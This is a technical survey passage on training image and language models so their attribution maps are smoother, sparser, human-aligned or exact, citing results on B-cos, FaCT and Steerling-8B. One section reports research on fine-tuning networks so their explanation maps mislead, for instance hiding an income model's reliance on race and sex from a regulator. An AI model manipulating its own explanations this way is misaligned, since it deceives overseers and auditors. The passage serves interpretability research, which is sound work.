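The type of filter also matters. With a median filter on Fashion-MNIST, the raw gradient's output instability fell to 10.01, lower than with ordinary training. But Integrated Gradients' instability rose to 11.94, compared with 9.19 for adversarial training alone.

Bhusal and colleagues surveyed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced which map.

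| Average rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information to understand the model's decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the model's classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When students saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the most comprehensible. These ratings measure how plausible a map looks, not how faithful it is to the network. On both datasets, the students also trusted the adversarially trained networks' classifications more than the ordinary network's, although the former made about twice as many mistakes. This suggests that a good-looking map can raise people's trust in a worse model.

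### Adding noise to the training images

Training on noisy images is simpler and needs no adversarial attacks. Smilkov and colleagues saw cleaner maps by eye when they trained this way, both in a handwritten-digit network and in a large ImageNet network. But Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the frequency content of the maps in their 2025 experiments and found that Gaussian noise during training had a negligible effect.

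A short calculation suggests how both could be right. Suppose the model trains with squared error on inputs with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$. For small noise, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 f(x)$$

Once the model fits the data, $f(x) - y$ is close to zero, so the last term nearly disappears and leaves a penalty on the length of the gradient. A network can reduce this penalty by shrinking its whole gradient evenly, which makes the output less sensitive but leaves the map just as grainy. Whether the map also becomes cleaner would then depend on the network and the amount of noise, which differed between the two studies.

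Smilkov and colleagues suggested two more direct penalties for future work. One penalises the size of the derivatives, and later researchers tried it with some success. The other penalises differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels. It would make maps look smooth even when the task depends on fine detail, so a network might lose accuracy on tasks such as reading small print.

### Penalising curvature

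Wang and colleagues penalise curvature itself. Their Smooth Surface Regularization adds a multiple of the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian to the training loss. Computing the Hessian of a deep network is expensive, and the second derivatives of a ReLU are zero wherever they exist. The loss still has curvature between the ReLU boundaries, though, because the softmax is curved. Wang and colleagues therefore use the formula

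$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits and $p$ is the list of class probabilities. They can get its largest eigenvalue from a small matrix with one row and column per class.

The formula leaves out the jumps in the gradient at the ReLU boundaries, which made the two-ReLU map unstable. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)$ times the squared length of the gradient of the logit difference. A network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more confident. For the linear classifier in the first section, the eigenvalue at the input (1, 2) is 0.84. Multiplying all the weights by 10 makes the logits' gradients ten times longer without changing any classification, but it lowers the eigenvalue to 0.02.

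The method nevertheless worked in their experiments, perhaps because shorter gradients also make the jumps smaller. They attacked the maps of CIFAR-10 networks with four sizes of pixel change, measured the cosine distances between the original and altered maps, and combined these into one score. A lower score means the maps are more stable. With ordinary training, the raw gradient scored 0.70 and SmoothGrad 0.62. The table shows the scores after three kinds of training meant to improve robustness. IG-NORM is an earlier method that penalises unstable Integrated Gradients maps.

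| Training | Training accuracy (%) | Hours per epoch | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 81.2 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial training | 82.9 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Changing the training helped more than smoothing the ordinary network's map, and doing both helped most for the first two methods. Changing the training also helped more on ImageNet, where SmoothGrad lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 0.93 to 0.49, while the raw gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.31.

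IG-NORM had by far the most stable maps, but its network misclassified half of the training images. Raising the curvature penalty from 0.3 to 0.9 also reduced training accuracy, from 81% to 62%, and didn't make the maps more stable on every measure. A network whose output doesn't depend on its input has a perfectly stable map, so comparisons of stability are only useful between networks of similar accuracy.

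### Smoothness from a high learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) propose a method that takes less compute: training with the highest learning rate that still works. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. Suppose that near a minimum the loss depends on one weight as $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$. A step of gradient descent then turns $w$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)w$, which grows in magnitude at every step if $\lambda$ is more than $2/\eta$. Training with a high learning rate therefore can't settle where the loss curves sharply as the weights change, and ends up in a flatter region.

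Flatness with respect to the weights should make a network robust to small changes in its input as well as its weights, because the first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Adding a small change $\delta$ to $x$ has the same effect on the output as adding $W\delta x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ to $W$.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this for whole networks. Up to approximation, raising the learning rate doesn't increase the expected curvature with respect to the input. The proof assumes that training has nearly converged, that the loss is twice differentiable (which ReLUs violate), and that a certain ratio between the size of the layers' activations and their sensitivity doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the last assumption on a small network for handwritten digits, where the ratio rose.

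They then compared seven ways to get a stable map on ImageNette. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map's direction that their attack could find, with a penalty for changing the output. Its maximum is about 2, and lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50: accuracy (%), sensitivity | Vision transformer: accuracy (%), sensitivity | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77, 0.61 | 67, 0.11 | Standard |
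| Smooth activation after training | 10, 0.00 | 59, 0.06 | Standard |
| Smooth activation during training | 75, 0.10 | 63, 0.07 | Standard |
| Penalty on the gradient's size | 84, 0.11 | 74, 0.08 | About 4 times slower |
| Adversarial training | 78, 0.21 | 68, 0.08 | Extra forward and backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79, 0.30 | 66, 0.10 | Extra forward and backward pass |
| High learning rate | 83, 0.10 | 73, 0.07 | Standard |

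Sharpness-aware minimisation is like adversarial training, except that the attack changes the weights instead of the image.

On ResNet-50, a high learning rate reduced sensitivity as much as training with a smooth activation, without extra computation, and accuracy rose by six points. The gradient penalty had similar results but took about four times as long. Smoother maps therefore don't always come with lower accuracy, though Bhusal and colleagues found large drops on the same dataset.

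The comparison favours the high learning rate, though. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the other methods at a lower learning rate because several of them failed at higher ones. The ordinary network also used the lower rate, so some of its poor accuracy may come from a setting that a developer would have tuned anyway. A developer who already uses the best learning rate may have little left to gain. The researchers trained every network from scratch on a ten-class dataset and left larger datasets and pretrained transformers to future work.

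Training the vision transformer with one high learning rate for the whole network was unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used a rate ten times lower for the final classification layer. The ordinary transformer's gradient maps were already quite stable, so there was less room for improvement than with the ResNet.

The benefit often disappears for attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each part of the image when it combines information. The softmax makes these weights add up to 1. An attack can hardly change the weights if they are always spread evenly, but it may move all the weight from one patch to another if they can concentrate. High learning rates made attention more concentrated, which allowed attacks to change the maps more. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that does not force the weights to add up to 1, a high learning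 rate made the attention maps more stable too, although this depended on which function they used. Developers who make this replacement also can't reuse the learned parameters of existing pretrained transformers.

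## Training the map to match human annotations

Penalties on sparsity or curvature apply equally to every part of an image. If someone has marked which parts of each training image matter, training can also favour maps that highlight those parts. The aim is usually to stop a network from using a shortcut, a feature (such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray) that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

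### A penalty on the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the method for neural networks. For each training image, an annotation $A_d$ is 1 if pixel $d$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Apart from weight decay, the loss for one image is

$$-\log P_y + \lambda\sum_d\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log P_k\Big)^2$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. The term on the left is the ordinary loss, and the other term penalises the gradient on the irrelevant pixels. Ross and colleagues did not try to enlarge the gradient on relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large it should be. Since the penalty uses probabilities, a network can't satisfy it just by adding the same function to every logit.

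They reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too. Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The digit determines the square's shade in the training images, but the shade is random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. When training penalized attribution to the square, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the same network trained on digits without squares.

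$\lambda$ is hard to choose because validation images often contain the same shortcut as the training images, so models that use the shortcut score better on them. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about equal.

### Flat at the training images, steep between them

Like the direct gradient penalties of the earlier sections, this one controls the slope only at the training images. Suppose a shortcut feature $s$ is 0 in every training image of one class and 1 in every training image of the other, and the network's output is $3s^2 - 2s^3$. The slope is $6s - 6s^2$, which is zero at 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero and the gradient map gives the shortcut a score of zero. But the output rises from 0 to 1 as $s$ does, so the prediction depends entirely on the shortcut.

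*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a small network with two input features. The gradient for the shortcut was close to zero at all the training points, but the decision boundary curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but weight decay smooths the network's response to every feature, including the ones it should use.

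They suggest altering the irrelevant features during training and requiring the model to give the same answer. This becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. In their example, $D$ irrelevant features each equal the target, and one relevant feature equals the target plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random noise on the irrelevant features, a linear model gives the relevant one a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.1 for 90 of them. They got their best results by combining the alterations with the gradient penalty.

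Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead penalise the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood of each image:

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

Here $m$ marks the irrelevant features, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\epsilon$. In the example above, the slope is 0.54 at a distance of 0.1 from either training value and 1.5 at a distance of 0.5, so the penalty is no longer zero. If the slope stays below some limit within 0.5 of both values, the outputs at the two values can't differ by more than that limit.

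Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it with random samples, an attack, or a provable upper bound. The table shows accuracy (%) on the group of images where each network did worst, for three of their six datasets.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Penalty on the raw gradient | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
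| Penalty on the SmoothGrad map | 85.3 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, random samples | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, attack | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, upper bound | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

These results measure behaviour, so they are good evidence that annotations can reduce reliance on a shortcut, although several of the plant results varied by more than 20 points between runs. Using SmoothGrad in the penalty made little difference, perhaps because positive and negative slopes can cancel in an average but not in a maximum.

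### Four tests with planted shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel compared several ways of using annotations. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top-left corner, a type of background that went with each kind of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained two kinds of network to recognise the clothing: a ResNet-18 from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer.

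The annotation for each image was a mask showing where the clothing was. They used it in four training objectives, two of which constrain the map while the other two alter the images:

| Objective | What the training adds | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Penalty on the share of the gradient map outside the clothing | Map |
| Alignment | Penalty on the mismatch between the gradient map and the mask | Map |
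| Sufficiency | Classifying the clothing on a plain background | Images |
| Uncertainty | Giving every class equal probability when the clothing is covered | Images |

The objectives come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which combined all four to train models that answer questions about images. The paper reports higher accuracy on both familiar and shifted test data. It also cites a finding that earlier gains from annotations in this task persisted when the annotations were random. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to use the annotated regions.

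For this reason, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network in four ways. The table shows the largest average gains for ResNet-18, in percentage points. The results for the transformer led to the same conclusions.

| Test | Constraining the map | Altering the images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the shortcut is random | Up to +1.6 | Up to +4.8 |
| Accuracy on the clothing alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone | Small, inconsistent gains | Clear gains from Sufficiency for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds |
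| Share of the map on the clothing | Up to +14 | Modest gains from Sufficiency |
| Faithfulness (deletion test) | Gains in some settings | Often lower with Sufficiency |

Constraining the map changed it much more than it changed the network's behaviour. The small accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by the network's accuracy on the same test images.

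The sufficiency objective worked better because it removes the shortcut from some training images, so the network has to learn to recognise the clothing without it. Sufficiency helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing. The uncertainty objective rarely improved accuracy, and the benefits of the four objectives didn't add up when all four were combined.

The improvement in the maps also depended on the attribution method. It was clearest for the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which are all close to the map used in training. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image). These three methods depend on how the output responds to large changes in the image.

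To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in steps and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. Let $L_i$ be 1 if the class is unchanged after step $i$ when the lowest-ranked pixels go first, and 0 otherwise. Let $M_i$ be the same when the highest-ranked go first. The score is

$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^n (L_i - M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

so early steps count most. When the coloured square matched 95% of the labels, the combined objective improved the ResNet on the other three tests but lowered this score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had moved the map towards the clothing more than it had moved the network, which still responded partly to the square. The ordinary network's map could score well precisely because it pointed at the square.

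Another possible reason is that a network trained with Sufficiency has seen many images that are mostly the average colour, which the deletion test also uses as its fill. Its predictions may therefore stay the same for longer whichever pixels are deleted first, which would lower the score even if the map were no worse. But replacing the fill with random noise led to similar conclusions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

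### Checking with a map that was not the target

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports a clearer case, in text classification, of a network that reduced the penalty without relying more on the annotated words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz fine-tuned a language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, penalising the difference between an attribution map and the words that annotators had marked as justifying the label. They then checked the model with other attribution methods.

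The table shows how well each map separates the words annotators marked from the rest, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and ALTI and DecompX also follow each word's influence through the whole network. For the last column, Ferreira and colleagues forced the penalty close to its lowest achievable value instead of balancing it against the classification loss.

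| Map used for the check | Ordinary training | Penalty on last-layer attention | Strict limit on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The penalty on last-layer attention more than doubled the score of the map it targeted but barely changed the scores of most other maps. By the last layer, the numbers at each word's position already contain information from other words, so attention to the marked positions doesn't mean the model uses only the marked words.

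This model nevertheless did slightly better on reviews from other sources. On one set of longer film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the two classes, rose from 91.0 to 93.1. The model probably didn't improve by relying more on the marked words, because the other maps showed little sign that it did.

The strict limit on attention rollout changed every map, which suggests that the model had come to rely more on the marked words. But its F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on new sentences from the training source and from 91.0 to 89.6 on the longer reviews. Across their models, Ferreira and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible the maps were and how well the model did on other sources. Their use of other attribution methods to check the model's reliance is indirect, since those methods could be wrong as well. Deleting the marked and unmarked words separately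 and comparing the effects would be a more direct test.

### Better X-ray predictions without better maps

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts and pneumonia. In the heart data, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two X-ray collections, and the pattern was reversed in the test set. In the pneumonia data, illness was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and this correlation was also reversed in the test set.

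They compared the penalty of Ross and colleagues with four other uses of the annotations. GradMask penalises, outside the annotated region, the gradient of the difference between the two logits. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises any resulting change in the network's internal representation. The discriminator method trains a second network to distinguish the representations of shuffled and unshuffled images, and trains the classifier to prevent this. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled images.

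Each cell gives the AUC and then the map's overlap with the annotated region. The AUC is the probability that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. The overlap is the area that the region shares with the gradient map's top pixels, divided by their combined area.

| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57, 0.38 | 0.21, 0.11 |
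| GradMask | 0.74, 0.57 | 0.49, 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.08 |
| Discriminator | 0.68, 0.36 | 0.62, 0.10 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.07 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff predicted best, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the annotated region than the ordinary network's did. Choosing the network with the best maps would have meant choosing GradMask, whose predictions were no better than chance.

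Maps and predictions did improve together on artificial images where the shortcut was a separate mark in the corner. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts in real X-rays may not have a specific location. Taking an X-ray from a different direction changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a mask can't separate the shortcut from the disease, just as it couldn't separate the tint from the clothing. They also caution that their datasets were small and the shifts were large.

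The Ross penalty may give weak results because it vanishes when two classes are equally likely, which is when even a shortcut's small effect on the logits can decide the prediction. With two classes, the gradient it penalises equals $P_0 - P_1$ times the gradient of the logit difference. GradMask's penalty doesn't have the factor $P_0 - P_1$.

### Matching where experts look

Annotations can also come from eye tracking. Gong and colleagues used bird photographs with gaze maps, which record where experts looked while identifying the species. They turned a penalty on the gradient at each pixel into an attack on the training images, using the same duality method they had used for sparsity. The penalty is heavier where the experts looked less. At the pixels where they looked most, the attack is reversed and lowers the loss, which rewards large gradients there.

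As the strength of the training increased, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the network's maps and in the experts' maps rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An intermediate strength gave 43% overlap and 66.7% accuracy. The ordinary network's maps covered the whole bird, while the experts often looked at one part, such as the head.

This is good evidence that training can make a gradient map match human attention more closely, with a moderate trade-off. But overlap with a gaze map measures the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Covering the bird's head and then its body would test whether training made the predictions depend more on the head.

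On artificial images with known differences between the classes, the gains from annotations were less clear. When Gong and colleagues counted only the distinguishing pixels as correct, the model trained with annotations highlighted 67% of them, and 28% of the pixels it highlighted were correct. Elastic-net training, which uses no annotations, scored 66% and 31%.

### Training a network to show a misleading map

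The same kind of objective can also train a model to produce maps that highlight the wrong region. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks with the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the distance between the map and a chosen target. When the target was the image border, a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps met their criterion for being fooled on 97% of 10,000 validation images, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%.

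They also trained networks to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in images that contained both. The swap succeeded for about 95% of test images on VGG19 when they targeted LRP, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The swap almost always failed on DenseNet121.

Fine-tuning might have changed what the networks relied on as well as their maps. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 that they had fine-tuned so that its map gave low scores to the pixels that originally ranked highest. When they altered pixels in the order of the original map, the predictions of the original and fine-tuned networks worsened almost identically. Altering pixels in the order of the new map worsened predictions less than altering them in random order. The fine-tuned network therefore still depended on the pixels that its new map scored low.

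In another example, a model that predicted people's incomes gave high LRP scores to race and sex. After fine-tuning, race and sex no longer received high scores, and accuracy was essentially the same. A regulator who saw only the new model and its maps could have concluded that it was fair.

The usual safeguards gave limited protection. Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomisation test but was easy to fool, and adversarial training didn't prevent the manipulation. Checking with a second attribution method helped only sometimes. When Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 to move the highlighted regions of its LRP maps to the image border, the training also fooled gradient maps at a late layer on 67% of images, but Grad-CAM maps on only 1%.

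SmoothGrad was much harder to manipulate. Producing a convincing false map lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 points, probably because the manipulation had to change the gradient throughout a neighbourhood instead of at a single point. Gradient fidelity doesn't measure this advantage of smoothing a finished map.

### When the map becomes the target

Dembinsky and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To see why this applies to maps, suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidate networks rely on a shortcut and the other half are sound. With ordinary training, the map falls on the object for 90% of the sound networks and 20% of the shortcut networks. A network whose map falls on the object then has an 82% chance of being sound.

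Now suppose training penalises bad maps, so that 98% of sound networks and 90% of networks that use the shortcut have good maps. If the training doesn't change how many networks use the shortcut, a network with a good map has only a 52% chance of being sound, up from 50% before anyone looked at its map. A good map does little to distinguish the two groups because nearly all networks in both now have one.

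The training may also reduce the number of shortcut networks, as it did for Ghitu and colleagues. But evidence for this has to come from a measure the training didn't optimise directly, such as accuracy on images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or the change in output when someone edits the shortcut.

The same reasoning applies less strongly to training for smooth or sparse gradients. After training with a sparsity penalty, a sparse map is no longer evidence that the network has found a few decisive features, because the penalty favours sparse maps anyway. But the penalty doesn't specify where the remaining scores should fall. If they fall on a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray, that is still a reason to test whether the network uses the mark.

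## Models designed so that their attributions can be exact or checked

Training a model on its attribution map can improve the map more than the model. Two other approaches don't require the map to look smooth. Some researchers design networks whose attributions come directly from the calculation that produces the output. Others train networks on the same kinds of altered input that people will later use to test the attributions.

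### B-cos networks

An ordinary unit in a ReLU network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)$. A B-cos unit, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, has no bias $b$. It scales the weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

$$f(x) = (\hat w\cdot x)\,\big|\cos(x,\hat w)\big|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 1$ the unit is linear. With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.5 halves the output compared with the linear unit. The output cannot exceed the length of $x$, and equals it only if the weights point exactly along the input. Training a network to give high scores therefore pushes its weights to line up with patterns in the images, which makes its maps easier to recognise.

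For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit multiplies $x$ by a fixed list of weights. The same holds for a whole layer, with a matrix $\tilde W(x)$ in place of the list. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, show how the layers combine:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_n(a_{n-1})\cdots\tilde W_2(a_1)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = \tilde W(x)\,x$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$. Multiplying the matrices gives a single matrix with one row per class. Multiplying each entry in a class's row by the corresponding input value gives that value's contribution to the class's logit. The contributions add up to the logit exactly, without a baseline to choose or an integral to approximate.

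### What the exact sum leaves open

An exact sum doesn't guarantee that the contributions predict what happens when the input changes. For example, a B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and input (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71, so its output is 0.71 and the contributions are 0.71 and 0. The unit's ordinary gradient is (1.06, −0.35), so a small increase in the second input lowers the output even though that input's contribution is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives values that also add up to 0.71, because doubling the input of a B-cos unit always doubles its output.

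| Change to the input | True change in output | Contributions predict | Gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature set to 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1.06 |
| Second feature set to 0 | +0.29 | 0 | +0.35 |

The second feature lowers the output by turning the input away from the weights. The contributions leave out this effect because they are computed with $\tilde W(x)$ held fixed, although it depends on the input. Each map is better for one of the two changes. Both are exact in that their values add up to the output.

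ReLU networks without biases also have contributions that sum exactly to the output. The appendix to *FaCT* points out that a ReLU also multiplies its input by a number that depends on the input, either 0 or 1. Such a network is therefore a single input-dependent linear map too, and its contributions are the gradient times the input. B-cos networks differ by putting pressure on the weights to align with the input. B-cos contributions explain one logit at a time, so they include anything that raises every class's logit equally.

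The usual pictures of B-cos maps are smoothed for display. The code that Böhle and colleagues released hides pixels with negative contributions and, by default, averages each pixel's opacity over a window of 15 by 15 pixels. The exact sum holds only for the unsmoothed contributions, so a faithfulness test should use those. Multiplying a map by the image gives black pixels zero attribution if black is encoded as zero. B-cos networks avoid this problem by representing each pixel as its three colour values and 1 minus each of them.

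### Tracing concepts with FaCT

A map that highlights a ball and a player doesn't explain why a network mistook basketball for volleyball. FaCT adds concepts as an intermediate level of explanation: patterns in the image contribute to concepts, which contribute to the logits.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer of a trained B-cos network, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The autoencoder re-expresses the layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a learned dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The layers above receive only this reconstruction, so the logits depend on nothing else. Because the autoencoder has no biases, the concept contributions add up to the logit, and pixel contributions add up to each concept's activation. In one example, a concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

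On ImageNet, inserting the autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks. It increased the time to process 50,000 images from 104 seconds to between 108 and 112.

To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from the most to the least important and recorded how fast the logit and the accuracy fell. Both fell faster when concepts were ranked by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random combinations of deletions. The comparison put Sobol indices at a disadvantage because there were so many concepts that even a reduced version needed more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

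At early layers, deleting a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active on every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they encode the average activation. When they protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden collapse disappeared and FaCT's ranking was still the best, which is good evidence that the ranking is useful. The experiment also shows that a concept can make a large, exact contribution without helping to explain why one image differs from another.

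In a user study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten images that most activated each concept and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the individual channels of a B-cos network, though these ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Adding maps of where each concept appeared raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. However, the plotted comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. Different people rated the two versions, so concepts selected for low scores from one group would tend to score higher with the other even if the maps didn't help.

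The exact sums don't determine what a concept means. For the basketball photograph, the researchers interpreted two of the shared concepts as "person with shirt" and "limbs", but an automatic labelling method named them "rugby" and "flexible". A different dictionary would also give a different decomposition that adds up just as exactly. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues varied how many concepts could be active at once, the dictionaries were similar but not identical, with stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70 at the two layers they tested.

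### Training a model to suit simple explanations

An earlier method, ExpO, kept the ordinary architecture and changed the training objective. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues described it in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020). For a training input $x$, the method samples nearby points $x'$, fits a linear function $g_x$ to the model's outputs there, and penalises the error of the fit:

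$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\big(f(x') - g_x(x')\big)^2\Big]$$

The penalty at $x = 0$ for the rippled line of the earlier sections is about 0.005 if the nearby points have a standard deviation of 0.1. Removing the ripple would reduce the penalty to zero. When the nearby points are Gaussian, the slope of the best fit is the SmoothGrad map, so ExpO in effect moves the model towards the substitute that SmoothGrad explains.

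Plumb and colleagues found that explanations fitted after training, such as those from LIME, were more stable for ExpO-trained models and predicted their outputs better. They were also more useful in a user study. The method needs no annotations, but it can't discourage a shortcut, because a linear model that relies on a hospital's mark has a penalty of zero. The explanations predict outputs better only for input changes about as large as those used in training.

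### Agreement and validity

ExpO builds one test of an explanation into training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, generalizes this idea. It defines an attribution as faithful for a stated set of changes, or interventions, if the attribution meets two conditions.

The first is agreement. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the change in a logit when someone makes the intervention, and let $\hat\Delta\ell$ be the change that the scores predict without running the model again. For every intervention in the set, the two must satisfy

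$$\big|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell\big| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The second condition, validity, requires that training covered the altered inputs or activations.

Suppose a word's score predicts that hiding the word will lower a logit by 2, and the logit falls by 1.8. With a tolerance of 0.5, the score meets the agreement condition. But if the model wasn't trained on inputs with hidden words, the fall may be partly a response to the unfamiliar gap. A map needs agreement to pass the test, but passing is meaningful only if the test is valid.

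Developers can meet the validity condition without a new architecture. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model, on texts in which a mask symbol replaces some tokens (words or parts of words). This did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test indicated that masked texts were no longer outside the model's training distribution. The fine-tuning gives developers a fair way to measure which maps are faithful, though it doesn't make any particular map faithful.

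A model trained this way also learns to predict hidden words from their context. Masking "capital" in "The capital of France is" may change the output little, because the model can infer the missing word. The test therefore measures what a word adds beyond what the model can infer from the rest of the text.

### A language model built around concepts

Guide Labs applied its definition to Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that writes by filling in masked tokens. Steerling is trained mainly to predict randomly masked tokens, so it learns to handle missing tokens from the start. During instruction tuning, Guide Labs masked tokens in the user's prompt as well as in the answer, so that masked prompts would still resemble the training data.

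For agreement, the model has a concept module just before its output layer. The module splits the final internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts, which Guide Labs derived by having other models label the training text. The second, $\hat u$, is a weighted sum of vectors for about three times as many unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the logit for a token $y$ with output weights $W_y$ splits in the same way:

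$$\ell_y = \hat k\cdot W_y + \hat u\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

If someone changes one concept's activation in the module and holds the rest fixed, its score predicts the change in the logit exactly.

This exactness is easy to achieve, as with B-cos networks. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were random. Guide Labs therefore adds training objectives that make the concepts match their labels, keep named and unnamed concepts separate, and shrink the remainder. Even then, a concept's name can be incomplete. In the paper's example, a "sports" concept also encodes gender, so its score is correct but its label is misleading.

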